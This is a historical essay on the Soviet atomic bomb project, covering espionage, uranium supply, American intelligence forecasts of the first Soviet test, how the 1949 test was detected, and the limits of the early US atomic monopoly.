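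On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree that made the bomb the state's first priority. The following January, he told Kurchatov to work "on a Russian scale" and spare no expense.

This supports Smyth's view that Hiroshima was the great disclosure, although Soviet physicists learned little from it that they did not already believe. It convinced the politicians, who had to fund the work, that a bomb could be built. It also gave them a motive to build one, because Stalin expected the Americans to use the bomb to dictate the post-war settlement. Both effects came on the same day, so there is no way to tell how much each contributed to the decree.

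### What the Smyth Report gave away

The Smyth Report, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, described the methods of enriching uranium, the building of reactors and the production of plutonium, but it did not mention implosion. It also explained which decisions Vannevar Bush had faced in December 1941.

Ord thinks that the report would have greatly helped most other countries but helped the Soviet Union relatively little, because spies had already supplied much of its contents. Its main value to Moscow was to confirm intelligence that Moscow did not entirely trust. This may understate the report's value, since Kurchatov had to keep the stolen papers from nearly all his staff, while anyone on the project could study the published report.

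The editors also mistakenly left a sentence about the xenon poisoning of reactors in the first printing. They removed it from the second, but Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line, noticed the missing sentence, and realised that xenon poisoning was important.

### What the spies supplied

Kurchatov noted in 1944 that the latest batch of documents he had reviewed was about 3,000 pages long. After the war, another Soviet official put the total at 10,000 pages. Most of the valuable material came from a few people.

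| Spy | Position | What Moscow received |
|---|---|---|
| John Cairncross | Private secretary to a British minister | The MAUD committee's findings, 1941 |
| Klaus Fuchs | Physicist in Britain, New York and Los Alamos | The theory of the main Oak Ridge process, the behaviour of plutonium, and a detailed description of the implosion bomb |
| Theodore Hall | Physicist at Los Alamos | A description of the implosion bomb and ways to purify plutonium |
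| David Greenglass | Army machinist at Los Alamos | Sketches of the explosive lenses, and details of the initiator |
| George Koval | Radiation officer at Oak Ridge | Details of initiators |
| Oscar Seborer | Army technician at Los Alamos | Unknown, but he worked on the circuit that fired the detonators |
| Alan Nunn May | British physicist in Canada | A general report, and samples of two kinds of uranium |
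| Donald Maclean | British diplomat in Washington | Probably the Anglo-American plan to buy up uranium |

Ord's list also includes "Perseus", an unidentified physicist who supposedly passed on 237 summaries of research papers. Carr (2020) reports in *Oscar Seborer* that scholars increasingly agree Perseus never existed.

Carr, a historian at Los Alamos, ranks Fuchs far above the others. Greenglass and Seborer each knew one part of the bomb, but Fuchs was a senior theorist who attended meetings across the laboratory and understood how implosion worked. He had also helped design the control system for the main enrichment plant earlier. He told Moscow about the spontaneous splitting of plutonium atoms, which Soviet scientists could not have measured because they had no plutonium. In June 1945 he described in detail the bomb the Americans were about to test. Khariton, who led the Soviet design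 work, wrote after the Cold War that the whole Soviet people should be grateful to Fuchs.

Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, points out that General Groves's officers tapped telephones and opened letters at Los Alamos but caught no spies there. The authorities identified Fuchs only in 1949, through decrypted Soviet messages. Many of the spies were communists, and during the war they were helping an American ally. The United States was openly sending the Soviet Union huge quantities of goods and industrial information. It even met an official Soviet request for a kilogram of uranium, although it made sure the sample was impure.

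Soviet secrecy made the stolen information less useful. Kurchatov could not tell his colleagues where his ideas came from, so he suggested promising lines of work at meetings and let them do the research, which earned him a reputation for extraordinary intuition. Khariton saw some of the material, but his team had to check all of it because Fuchs might have been wrong or deliberately misleading them. Hall's separate description made deception less likely.

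### German specialists and German uranium

The Soviet Union took about 200 specialists from Germany. Most of the leading nuclear scientists had gone west, and those who came worked mainly on enriching uranium and other supporting tasks, not on designing the bomb. The most useful was Nikolaus Riehl, who helped set up production of the uranium metal that the reactors needed. He was the only German to receive the title Hero of Socialist Labour after the 1949 test.

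Germany's uranium was more valuable to the Soviet bomb project than its scientists. In 1945 a Soviet search party that included Khariton found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in the town of Neustadt. Kurchatov later estimated that this saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. American troops had already removed about 1,000 tons from territory due to pass to Soviet control, and Groves had arranged the bombing of a uranium metal plant north of Berlin.

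### The attempt to corner uranium

Groves also wanted to deny the Soviet Union ore from the rest of the world. In 1944 the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust to buy rights to uranium and thorium, which can also be used to make a nuclear explosive. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014), Groves's staff surveyed deposits in more than fifty countries, and the project hid the cost from Congress by passing tens of millions of dollars through his personal bank account. In 1945 Belgium granted the Trust exclusive rights to the output of the Shinkolobwe mine in the Congo, the source of the Manhattan Project's best ore.

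Groves (1945) reported in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman* that the Trust's countries controlled 97 per cent of uranium output from countries already producing it. Gordin writes that the Trust held 97 per cent of the world's known uranium, which is broader than what Groves reported. Groves also described large deposits of poor ore that a country could develop over ten years or more if cost were no object. The Trust's countries had only 35 per cent of these, and Russia and Argentina had the rest. Groves added that Russia probably could not use its own ore "unless costs of production are completely disregarded", and that total control of the world's supply was impossible.

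Stalin pursued the bomb without regard for the money or labor it required. In August 1945 his government did not know where its uranium would come from, because nobody had prospected seriously. In 1946 it found large deposits in the Ore Mountains, in the Soviet zone of Germany. That zone and Czechoslovakia provided most of the early supply. Prisoners mined newly discovered deposits in Central Asia. Holloway cites official figures for 1951 of more than 600,000 people in the atomic project: about 200,000 mining in Eastern Europe, more than 100,000 prospecting and mining in the Soviet Union, over 200,000 in construction, and about 100,000 in the laboratories and plants. That was more than four times the peak workforce of the Manhattan Project, in a country that had lost some 26 million people in the war.

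Gordin argues that Groves failed to account for Stalin's command over labour. Stalin could use terror to speed up mining and construction more easily than physics research. He could also neglect an impoverished population and strip factories from Eastern Europe without facing unrest at home.

Gordin also concludes that the uranium shortage significantly hampered the Soviet project, but the delay is hard to measure. If 100 tons of German oxide saved a year, keeping ore out of Soviet hands must have slowed the project in 1945 and 1946. By 1948 the mines were supplying enough for industrial use. Part of the early shortage came from a lack of Soviet prospecting, which would have held up the project even without the Trust. A delay of about a year seems plausible, but several years seems too long.

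### How the stolen design weakened the embargo

The Trust could not keep all uranium from the Soviet Union, so its value depended on how long the Soviets would take to build a bomb from the uranium they had. Without the implosion design, they would have had to either build enrichment plants and make a gun-type bomb, or make plutonium and then discover for themselves that it would not work in a gun.

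Soviet uranium enrichment was very slow and produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Holloway says that if highly enriched uranium had been available earlier, the first Soviet bomb would have been a gun-type weapon. Because of intelligence from Fuchs and Hall, Kurchatov could instead put his scarce uranium into a reactor, knowing that a working bomb design existed for the plutonium it would produce.

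Using plutonium removed the need for enrichment, which would have delayed the Soviets even after they had found enough ore. It did not necessarily reduce the amount of ore needed. Ord estimates that the American plutonium programme used about 500 tonnes of natural uranium for several bombs. Control of uranium and secrecy about design therefore depended on each other, and losing one made the other less effective. The 1943 reports had a similar effect, because they showed that natural uranium was good enough for a reactor.

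### The first Soviet device

Kurchatov's experimental reactor started in December 1946, four years after the first American one. The first production reactor, near Chelyabinsk in the Urals, started in June 1948. Problems with that reactor and with extracting plutonium delayed the bomb. Kurchatov had originally promised one for 1947, and Beria had to tell Stalin more than once that it would be late.

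Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov chose to copy the American design because they were under pressure to finish quickly. They also had reason to fear failure. At the test, Beria drove over to a physicist who had seen an American explosion in the Pacific in 1946 and asked him whether this one had looked the same.

The device exploded at Semipalatinsk with a force of about 22 kilotons of TNT, according to Lobner in *CIA’s 1950 Nuclear Security Assessments After the Soviet’s First Nuclear Test*. The Soviets called it RDS-1, and American analysts called it Joe-1. It had the same design as the American bomb, but some parts probably differed because exact copying would have been more expensive.

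### How much time espionage saved

The usual estimate is that spying saved the Soviet atomic programme one to two years. Gordon Dean, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, gave that figure for Fuchs alone in November 1950, according to a newspaper report, *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of documents on the 1949 test, repeats "a year or two" for Soviet intelligence as a whole and cites Holloway. Repetition makes the estimate look better established than it is, because none of these people could compare the Soviet programme with one that had no spies.

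*Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study by the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, concluded that four people had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. The study argued that the American project would have been at least 18 months further on if the United States had known early in the war what the Soviet Union had learned by the end of 1945. The project would have avoided false leads, such as building three kinds of enrichment plant when one proved far superior.

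That argument has several weaknesses. It considers how much the information would have helped the United States, which had plenty of uranium and undamaged factories. The Soviet Union pursued every route anyway, and enrichment contributed nothing to its first bomb. One of the four, the physicist Bruno Pontecorvo, had fled to the Soviet Union in 1950, but the staff had no proof that he had spied before then. The staff also conceded that the Soviets might have succeeded unaided.

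The historian Richard Rhodes, whom Ord cites, estimates that spying gave the Soviets a two-year head start, mainly because spies revealed the plutonium route in March 1943 and the Soviets would otherwise have learned of it in August 1945. But Kurchatov had only a small laboratory and very little uranium during those years, so the head start was worth less than two years of the later crash programme.

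The implosion design is a better reason to think that the spies saved the Soviets a lot of time. If there had been no spies, but Hiroshima, the Smyth Report and Stalin's decree had all come when they did, the Soviets would have known by the end of August 1945 that plutonium was worth making, but not that it needed implosion. Flerov had helped to discover spontaneous fission in uranium in 1940, so they would probably have looked for it in plutonium, but only once a reactor had produced some. They would then have had to invent the explosive lenses, which took Los Alamos about a year with perhaps the best group of physicists and explosives experts ever assembled. They could have done some of that work while building the reactors. If it had failed, they might have had enough enriched uranium for a gun-type bomb in 1951 or soon after.

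This makes a first test between 1950 and 1952 likely. Holloway's own estimate in *Stalin and the Bomb* is 1951 or 1952, a saving of two to three years, which is longer than the figure others cite from him. The next Soviet test, in September 1951, used an improved implosion bomb with new lenses and a new core. By then Soviet designers could clearly do more than copy, although they had learned from the American design.

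Checking a stolen design is normally quicker than inventing one and avoids the risk of spending years on the wrong idea, although some argue that the time spent checking cancelled much of the benefit. Mark Kramer, a Cold War specialist at Harvard, says in The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) that espionage kept Soviet scientists away from false leads and helped them much more than they liked to admit.

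Even with the 10,000 pages, the Soviet Union took longer than the United States to build a bomb. Its first test came four years after Stalin's decree, whereas the Americans had needed less than three years from the appointment of Groves in September 1942. Britain did not test a bomb until October 1952, although its scientists had worked at Los Alamos and Fuchs was a senior physicist at its main atomic laboratory from 1946 until his arrest in early 1950. Both countries had access to Fuchs's knowledge, but the Soviet Union put far more labour into the project and finished three years earlier.

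## American forecasts of the first Soviet bomb and why they were wrong

American military and diplomatic plans after the war depended partly on how long the atomic monopoly would last. Many people predicted when the Soviet Union would have its first bomb, and almost all of them predicted too late a date. On 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test, CIA analysts still thought mid-1953 was the most probable date.

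### The forecasts

Gordin collected most of the individual forecasts below, and Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traced the CIA's own series.

| Date | Forecaster | When the Soviet Union would have a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| 28 September 1945 | General Groves, to the War Department | 5 years with a major effort, 7 to 10 at a peacetime pace (1950 to 1955) |
| 9 October 1945 | Groves, to the House of Representatives | 5 to 20 years (1950 to 1965) |
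| 18 October 1945 | Leo Szilard, physicist | 6 years (1951) |
| 29 November 1945 | Groves, to the Senate | 15 to 20 years, "more likely the latter" (1960 to 1965) |
| 10 December 1945 | Senator Arthur Vandenberg | Perhaps 2 years (1947) |
| 1946 | Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 5 years (1951) |
| 31 October 1946 | CIA | 1950 to 1953 |
| 15 December 1947 | CIA | Doubtful before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 |
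| April 1948 | Robert Oppenheimer, wartime head of Los Alamos | Not "for a long time to come" |
| May 1948 | Arthur Compton, physicist | At least 4 years (1952), and perhaps not before 1970 |
| July 1948 | CIA | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| July 1948 | British Joint Intelligence Committee | January 1951 |
| November 1948 | William Laurence, journalist | About 4 years (1952) |
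| 24 August 1949 | CIA | Most probably mid-1953 |

Only Vandenberg predicted too early a date, and within six months he had changed his estimate to at most five years. Groves's three estimates differ partly because he attached different conditions to them. In October he described a great power starting with no particular ideas, and said everything depended on how "all-out" its effort was. In November he assumed that the Soviets would work in complete secrecy. The real programme was all-out and started with many ideas, so the low end of his ranges fitted it best.

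The CIA, then called the Central Intelligence Group, produced its first forecast in October 1946. It gave a wide range of dates, the earliest of which was only four months after the first Soviet test. By July 1948 the analysts had settled on a most probable date, which was almost four years too late. In Steury's words, the projections became "more precise but less accurate".

### Surveys of uranium ore

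Most of the CIA's atomic analysts were physicists and engineers who had come from the Manhattan Project. They hoped to follow Soviet progress through published papers, but by 1948 no useful scientific information was coming out of the Soviet Union, and the United States had no agents there. Soviet public statements did not help either. In November 1947 the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, said that the secret of the bomb had "long ceased to be a secret", 21 months before his government had a bomb. The analysts therefore worked from what they thought they could measure, beginning with uranium.

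American forecasters took their figures for Soviet ore from geological surveys made before the war, when few people were looking for uranium. In June 1947 they estimated that the Soviet Union had 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and 2,200 tons of uranium in reserves. They knew that a German mining expert was prospecting for uranium near Tashkent, but not that the Soviet Union was already exploiting deposits in the Urals.

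Better evidence changed the forecast less than it should have. In the *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), CIA director Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter told President Truman that earlier estimates of Soviet reserves had been too low. The analysts therefore raised the number of bombs they expected by 1955, to at most 20 if the first came in 1953 and at most 50 if it came in 1950, but they did not change their forecast of when the first would come.

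Ore was in any case a poor guide to that date. In *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*, Lowenhaupt recalls the working figures he and his fellow analysts used. A reactor would yield 200 to 400 grams of plutonium for each ton of uranium that went through it, and a large one needed about 100 tons to start. The bomb tested in New Mexico contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, which at those rates required 15 to 30 tons of uranium. Even the low figure of June 1947 was enough uranium to fill one reactor and make a first bomb. A shortage of ore would have done much more to limit the later arsenal than to delay the first test.

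### The American timetable

The analysts had little evidence, so they estimated a date by assuming that the Soviet project would pass through the same stages as the American one. In June 1947 they judged that the Soviets had at most a small experimental reactor, like the one that started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. The Americans had taken two years and seven months to go from that reactor to the New Mexico test. Adding that interval to June 1947 gives January 1950, which the analysts called "the absolute lower limit".

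Steury argues that American experience was not a valid timetable for the Soviet project, because it made no allowance for espionage, published information, German specialists or the certainty that a bomb would work. But the method would have given nearly the right answer with the right starting date. Kurchatov's experimental reactor started on 25 December 1946. The American interval between first reactor and first bomb test, counted from that day, ends on 8 August 1949, three weeks before the actual Soviet test. The close match is partly luck, since the Soviet advantages happened to offset the damage of the war. Still, the error in the CIA's *earliest* date came mostly from not knowing when the reactor had started. Lowenhaupt says the analysts placed the start in mid- to late 1947 and based their earliest date of mid-1950 on it.

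The most probable date, mid-1953, needs another explanation. It implied that the Soviets would take about three years longer than the Americans had.

### Low opinions of Soviet industry

Many Americans who had built the atomic plants thought that Soviet industry could not do the same. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, describes what businessmen told Groves and the government in May and June 1945. An official of DuPont, the company that built the Hanford reactors, remembered an ammonia plant in Moscow where the workers had let machinery "pound itself to death", and he doubted that the Soviets would live long enough to build a Hanford. DuPont's president estimated that they would need at least four or five years if they already had the basic plans. The vice president of Union Carbide estimated at least ten years for a gaseous diffusion plant, the main type of enrichment plant at Oak Ridge,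 and five for its porous barriers alone.

Some of these answers were closer than others. Soviet enrichment was indeed slow. The DuPont president's figure for the plutonium plant pointed to 1949 or 1950, although the first Soviet production reactor was running after only three years. A country needs just one route to a bomb, so Groves should have paid most attention to the quickest. Instead he kept stressing the size of the whole American effort. In a June 1948 magazine article, he wrote that the Soviets could not build a bomb within a decade even if the United States had sent them all its blueprints on the day Japan surrendered. He mentioned that the diffusion plant alone had needed 12,000 construction drawings, but that plant produced enriched uranium, which the first Soviet bomb did not use.

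The CIA also expected delay because it believed that export controls were working. In April 1946 the United States restricted sales of vacuum pumps, which stopped an order from the Soviet trading company in New York. The following year the American command in Europe blocked shipments of pumps and heat-resistant steel to the Soviet zone of Germany. In March 1948 analysts judged that Soviet atomic plants were running close to capacity for lack of laboratory equipment. Steury thinks this belief probably explains why the forecast slipped to 1953. Lowenhaupt, who favoured the controls, could not say whether they had slowed the Soviet programme, but they certainly made Soviet and East European factories learn to produce a wider range of equipment.

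### The calcium from Bitterfeld

The best evidence of Soviet progress came from a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany. A reactor needs very pure uranium metal, which can be made by heating uranium fluoride with calcium. Any boron in the calcium would pass into the uranium, where it would absorb neutrons and could stop the chain reaction, so the calcium must first be distilled to remove the boron.

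In December 1946 an engineer from Bitterfeld told the Americans in Berlin that the works had begun to make 500 kilograms of calcium metal a day. By mid-January other sources had confirmed this and said that the Soviets wanted 30 tons a month, all distilled, which was more than any ordinary industry wanted. Lowenhaupt says American firms made only 3 to 5 tons a year for non-atomic uses, though Steury gives that figure as total American output. The American atomic plants mostly used magnesium instead, so a fairer comparison is with Bitterfeld's own wartime output for makers of radio valves, which was about 5 tons a month of a less pure product.

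The analysts soon learned that the calcium was going to Elektrostal, a town east of Moscow. A source inside the works supplied papers for three rail cars of it that left for the town on 26 July 1947. A German physicist who had interviewed for a job there before fleeing west had already reported that Nikolaus Riehl's team was making uranium in Elektrostal. A British agent at Bitterfeld later sent out monthly lists of each box shipped.

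Thirty tons of calcium a month was enough to make about 60 tons of uranium. In their June 1947 report, the analysts recognised that the Soviets appeared to be building two large plutonium reactors. But they then wrote that such a project "cannot be supported by the estimated reserves of uranium ore" and concluded that the programme was going badly. They had trusted a guess at the ore reserves over records of actual deliveries. Lowenhaupt later called this "hubris".

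Steury and Burr both write that the CIA's estimators paid little or no attention to Bitterfeld. Lowenhaupt, who was one of the people responsible, says that the 1948 and 1949 estimates did use the calcium figures, but that the analysts let the ore figures override them. In mid-1949 the Soviets had enough distilled calcium to make 1,500 tons of uranium, but the analysts estimated that they probably had enough ore for only 850 tons, and so assumed a smaller programme. Lowenhaupt had reason to defend the work, but the June 1947 report supports his main point that the analysts had the information, though they misjudged it.

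A change in Soviet orders to Bitterfeld gave a clue to the date of the test, which larger uranium figures would not have done. In November 1946 the Soviets sent purity requirements that seemed to come straight from theory. In February 1947 they replaced these with much more realistic ones. Kurchatov's reactor had started in between, and Lowenhaupt believes that it caused the change. The analysts supposed that the Soviets had learned the new values from a small test assembly that could not sustain a chain reaction. Had they read the change correctly, their earliest date for a Soviet bomb would have been at least six months earlier.

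British and American intelligence officers took the calcium seriously enough that in 1948 they decided to sabotage it by having the British agent add boron. The boron was to be nearly 90 per cent boron-10, the form that absorbs neutrons, compared with about 20 per cent in natural boron. A small amount could then spoil the uranium without standing out in a chemical analysis. But Bitterfeld stopped distilling calcium for a year, and the agent refused to add the larger dose that undistilled calcium would have needed. After the Soviet test, the sabotage no longer had a purpose.

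### Espionage and scattered responsibility

None of the forecasters made a proper allowance for atomic spies. Gordin notes that Groves, who knew more than anyone about Soviet penetration of his project, seems to have left espionage out of his forecast. The CIA thought poor ore cancelled any advantage from spying, and as late as July 1950, months after the arrest of Klaus Fuchs, its analysts still believed the Soviets had gained nothing from it.

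Nobody was clearly in charge of the question either. During the war Groves had controlled all atomic intelligence, and his staff had correctly concluded in 1944 that Germany would not have a bomb in time. Houghton (2013), in *The Principal Uncertainty*, argues that the government dismantled this system after the war and scattered the work among many agencies. Officials were slow to rebuild it because they thought they had years to spare, and poor intelligence kept leading them to predict a distant date, which made rebuilding seem less urgent. The argument is persuasive, though part of the system survived. Lowenhaupt's section of the Manhattan Project moved as a unit to the new agency in 1947, but without Groves's authority to direct everyone else.

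The CIA office responsible for estimates wrote about 80 of them between 1946 and 1949, none devoted to the Soviet bomb. Its analysts were busy with Soviet intentions, the Berlin blockade and the Italian elections. Other agencies had a stake in the forecast. Gordin points out that the Air Force, which would deliver atomic bombs, expected the Soviets to have them soon, while the Navy, which had reason to fear the bomb would make it obsolete, favoured a later date.

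### What "five years" meant

Forecasters seldom said exactly what they were forecasting, and Gordin shows that this let them repeat the same number for years. People who said "five years" in 1945 were still saying it in 1947 and 1949, by which time they meant five years from then. The two dates the CIA gave in 1948 fit this pattern, since 1950 was five years after the first American bombs and 1953 was five years after the forecast. People had reached the number by different and sometimes contradictory arguments, so their agreement made it look more reliable than it was.

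The CIA's first forecast was vague in this way. In October 1946 its analysts expected a bomb to reach "the stage of production" between 1950 and 1953. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949 but did not make bombs in quantity until 1953. If "production" meant regular manufacture, the forecast was correct. The later papers can't be defended this way, because they refer explicitly to the first bomb.

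### Why better-informed people guessed later

Gordin finds that people with more access to secret information tended to predict later dates, while people with less access guessed earlier and came closer to the truth. Groves, the clearest example, knew how much industry the bomb had required and that his organisation had secretly bought up most of the known uranium. Most outsiders knew neither fact in any detail. Many physicists thought the real secret was the physics, which they knew their Soviet colleagues could work out.

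Groves's extra information was mostly accurate, and problems with ore and industry did delay the Soviet project more than physics did. But he overlooked how far Stalin could force the pace. The physicists' forecasts were closer partly because they left out both these obstacles and Stalin's ruthlessness in overcoming them, and the two omissions partly offset each other.

The pattern is based on only a handful of people, and some do not fit it. Bethe had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos and knew a great deal, yet his estimate of 1951 was among the best. Compton, a senior figure in the wartime project, and Laurence, a journalist, both gave 1952 as a likely date, though Compton thought the bomb might come much later. The forecasters' temperaments and opinions of the Soviet Union may have mattered as much as their access to secret information.

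### Hillenkoetter's defence

On 17 October 1949 Hillenkoetter told Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that the CIA had made an "error of a few months" and added, "I don't think we were taken by surprise." He was measuring the error from mid-1950, ten months after the test.

The documents do not support him. In July 1948 he had told Truman that a Soviet bomb was "remotely possible" by mid-1950 at the earliest, and that the most probable date was mid-1953. At the hearing the committee's chairman, Senator Brian McMahon, read out a 1949 estimate that gave the same most probable date. The bomb came three years and ten months before that date and ten months before the earliest one. The ten-month error was serious because a forecaster's earliest possible date should almost never turn out to be too late.

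The State Department's covering note to the estimate of 1 July 1949 counts slightly in his favour, because it stressed mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb and said little about 1953. The note cited evidence that the Soviets had finished a plant for extracting plutonium, and explained that military planners preferred the safe assumption of steady Soviet progress. A planner who read it would have prepared for a bomb in about a year. Representative Chet Holifield also reminded his colleagues that nobody could get intelligence from Russia "like you order groceries", but Senator Eugene Millikin called the forecast a "very bad mis-estimate".

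Another senator asked how the Soviets could have "stumble[d] on to the very best way" to make a bomb without help. Hillenkoetter credited the quality of Soviet science.

### How the United States found out

The United States detected the test because a few officials had begun preparing before the forecast dates. In April 1947 Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, asked who was watching for foreign nuclear explosions and learned that nobody was. That September General Eisenhower, then head of the Army, gave the job to the air force. According to Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb*, Oppenheimer doubted that aircraft could collect debris from a distant explosion, because the particles would be too few and too small. Frederick Henriques, chief scientist at a small company, Tracerlab, calculated that the hot vapour would condense into larger particles, and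 American tests in the Pacific in 1948 proved him right.

By the spring of 1949 weather aircraft with paper filters were making regular flights from Alaska. On 3 September one of these aircraft arrived from Japan with a filter that gave 85 radioactive counts a minute. This triggered an alert only because the air force had recently lowered the threshold from 100 counts to 50. The previous 111 alerts had all had natural causes. Northrup and Rock, writing in the CIA's journal, describe a chart that still hung in the analysis centre in Washington that weekend. It gave 1951 as the earliest date for a Soviet test and 1953 as the most likely.

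A second filter from the same flight gave 153 counts. By 16 September, 92 special flights between Guam, the North Pole and the British Isles had brought back more than 500 radioactive samples. British aircraft also found the cloud, after the Americans warned that it would pass north of Scotland.

Tracerlab's chemists dissolved the filters and separated the different fission products, the lighter atoms that remain when uranium or plutonium nuclei split. Each product decays at its own fixed rate, so the proportions between them show their age. Barium-140, for example, halves every 13 days and zirconium-95 every 64. After *t* days the ratio of barium to zirconium is

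starting ratio × 2^(−t/13) ÷ 2^(−t/64)

and after 13 days it has fallen to about 58 per cent of its starting value. Chemists knew the starting ratio from American explosions and could work back to the date. A bomb creates all its products at the same instant, so every pair gives the same date. A reactor makes them over weeks or months, and the dates disagree.

In the CIA's *Report of Surveilance*, dated 9 September 1949, Hillenkoetter gave Truman four possible explanations: an atomic explosion in Asia, a volcano north of Japan, gases from Hanford, or an accident at a Soviet atomic plant. Chemical analysis soon ruled out the last three and showed that the device was a plutonium bomb with a uranium shell, like the Nagasaki bomb, and that it had exploded in the last days of August. Weak sound signals in old recordings later helped analysts fix the place and time more exactly.

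Meanwhile, by 16 September the Pentagon's research board had approved an order cancelling further spending on the detection system, and the board's chairman had to reverse the decision. A panel under Vannevar Bush, which included Oppenheimer, then reviewed the evidence and confirmed that the Soviets had tested a bomb.

Truman waited before telling the public about the test. According to notes kept with the White House's *Statement by the President* (1949), he wanted to be certain, and he thought the news would be too much of a shock when Britain was about to devalue the pound. On 23 September his aides were discussing whether to wait a few more days when a caller warned that a rumour of the test was about to reach the press. The White House announced the test at once. The announcement surprised the Soviet government, which had not known that the Americans could detect a test. It later learned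 the method from spies at the British embassy in Washington.

On 20 September, three days before the announcement, CIA analysts issued a paper that again gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. That same day, Bush's panel wrote to the head of the Air Force to confirm that the Soviets had already tested one. Few people were cleared to know about the detection system, and the analysts may not have heard. The CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949), issued as a correction on 25 October, compared the test only with the earliest date in the previous forecast, mid-1950, and inferred that at least one Soviet production reactor must have been running since about October 1948.

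## What the United States gained from being the only atomic power

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, but by the official count it had no more than thirteen for at least the first two years. During the monopoly, the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, and blockaded West Berlin. Historians still disagree about whether the Soviet Union would have gone further without the American bomb.

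### The number of bombs

Very few Americans knew the size of the stockpile. Senator McMahon said in a 1949 speech that only the atomic energy commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010). Stalin was in some ways better informed. *Defense's Nuclear Agency 1947-1997*, an official history from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, notes that he knew from Klaus Fuchs, and perhaps from other spies, that the United States had few bombs.

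The Department of Energy (1993) eventually released the official stockpile figures. Gartner gives higher figures in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's count of 56 weapons in January 1949 fits the official figures better.

| Year | Official count | Gartner's count |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |
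| 1950 | 299 | 369 |

The early American stockpile consisted largely of unassembled weapons. An engineer recalls in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* that in 1946 nobody planned to store finished bombs. The parts stayed separate, and a special team would assemble them only shortly before use. When Truman learned the true state of the stockpile in 1947, a witness thought he "looked grim and gray". Military planners estimated at the time that defeating the Soviet Union would take about 400 bombs, according to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002).

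The shortage was partly technical. Many scientists had left Los Alamos after the war, and problems with the Hanford reactors threatened the supply of plutonium. But the government also chose not to spend more. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, Groves's former deputy, told a military conference in September 1946 that a few billion dollars would buy a few thousand bombs in a few years, but the government did not provide the money. Output rose sharply only after tests in the Pacific in the spring of 1948 proved two improvements. One was a core that combined plutonium with the more plentiful enriched uranium. The other was a gap between the core and the surrounding shell, which let the shell gather speed before striking the core and raised the yield by 75 per cent for the same amount of material. The first mass-produced bomb followed in March 1949, five months before the Soviet test.

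### Aircraft, crews and custody

Only specially modified B-29 bombers could carry an atomic bomb. The United States had 46 at the end of the war and 23 at the end of 1946. It also had too few people who could assemble the weapons. The civilian Atomic Energy Commission kept custody of the bombs, arguing that the armed forces lacked the expertise, but the military unit that was supposed to acquire it could not do so without access to the bombs. Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, reports an estimate that the one atomic bomber group would have needed five or six days to collect its bombs and reach a forward base.

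Moody (1995), in *Building a Strategic Air Force*, dates the decision to build a strong atomic strike force to the end of 1947, more than halfway through the monopoly. The force was still in poor condition the following summer. During the Berlin crisis, the Air Force asked the aviator Charles Lindbergh to inspect Strategic Air Command, which would have carried out any atomic attack. Meilinger (2014), in *How LeMay Transformed Strategic Air Command*, quotes his verdict that its personnel were "not sufficiently experienced in their primary mission". In January 1949 the command's new head, General Curtis LeMay, ordered a mock attack on Dayton, Ohio, and no crew completed it as briefed. By then the United States had more than 120 aircraft that could carry atomic bombs, but only six teams to assemble the bombs.

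### What the war plans expected

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had no agreed plan for war with the Soviet Union until 1948. *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy, 1947-1949* (Condit, 1996) describes the first one, HALFMOON. Its planners expected Soviet armies to overrun Western Europe and drive towards the oil of the Middle East. Allied troops in Germany would withdraw to the Rhine and then to French and Italian ports for evacuation. Within fifteen days, bombers flying from Britain, Okinawa and the Suez area would begin attacking Soviet industry with atomic bombs. Admiral William Leahy questioned whether the country should rely on the bomb alone when the President might not authorise its use.

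The next plan, TROJAN, which the Chiefs approved in January 1949, called for dropping 133 bombs on 70 cities, including eight on Moscow and seven on Leningrad. The Chiefs believed that the stockpile and two months of wartime production would be enough, but this is hard to reconcile with the official figures. The United States had 56 bombs that month and built 123 in all of 1949, or about 20 every two months. The stockpile did not reach 133 until some time during 1949, so for nearly all of the monopoly the United States had too few bombs to carry out the plan.

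Planners also knew little about what they would be bombing. An earlier study, PINCHER, was limited to generalities because there was so little intelligence on Soviet targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans*.

### The Harmon Report

In October 1948 the Secretary of Defense, James Forrestal, asked what the atomic attack in the war plans would achieve. A committee of six officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon of the Air Force replied in May 1949. Its report, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949), assumed that every bomb would reach its target area and that half would land within 3,000 feet of the aiming point.

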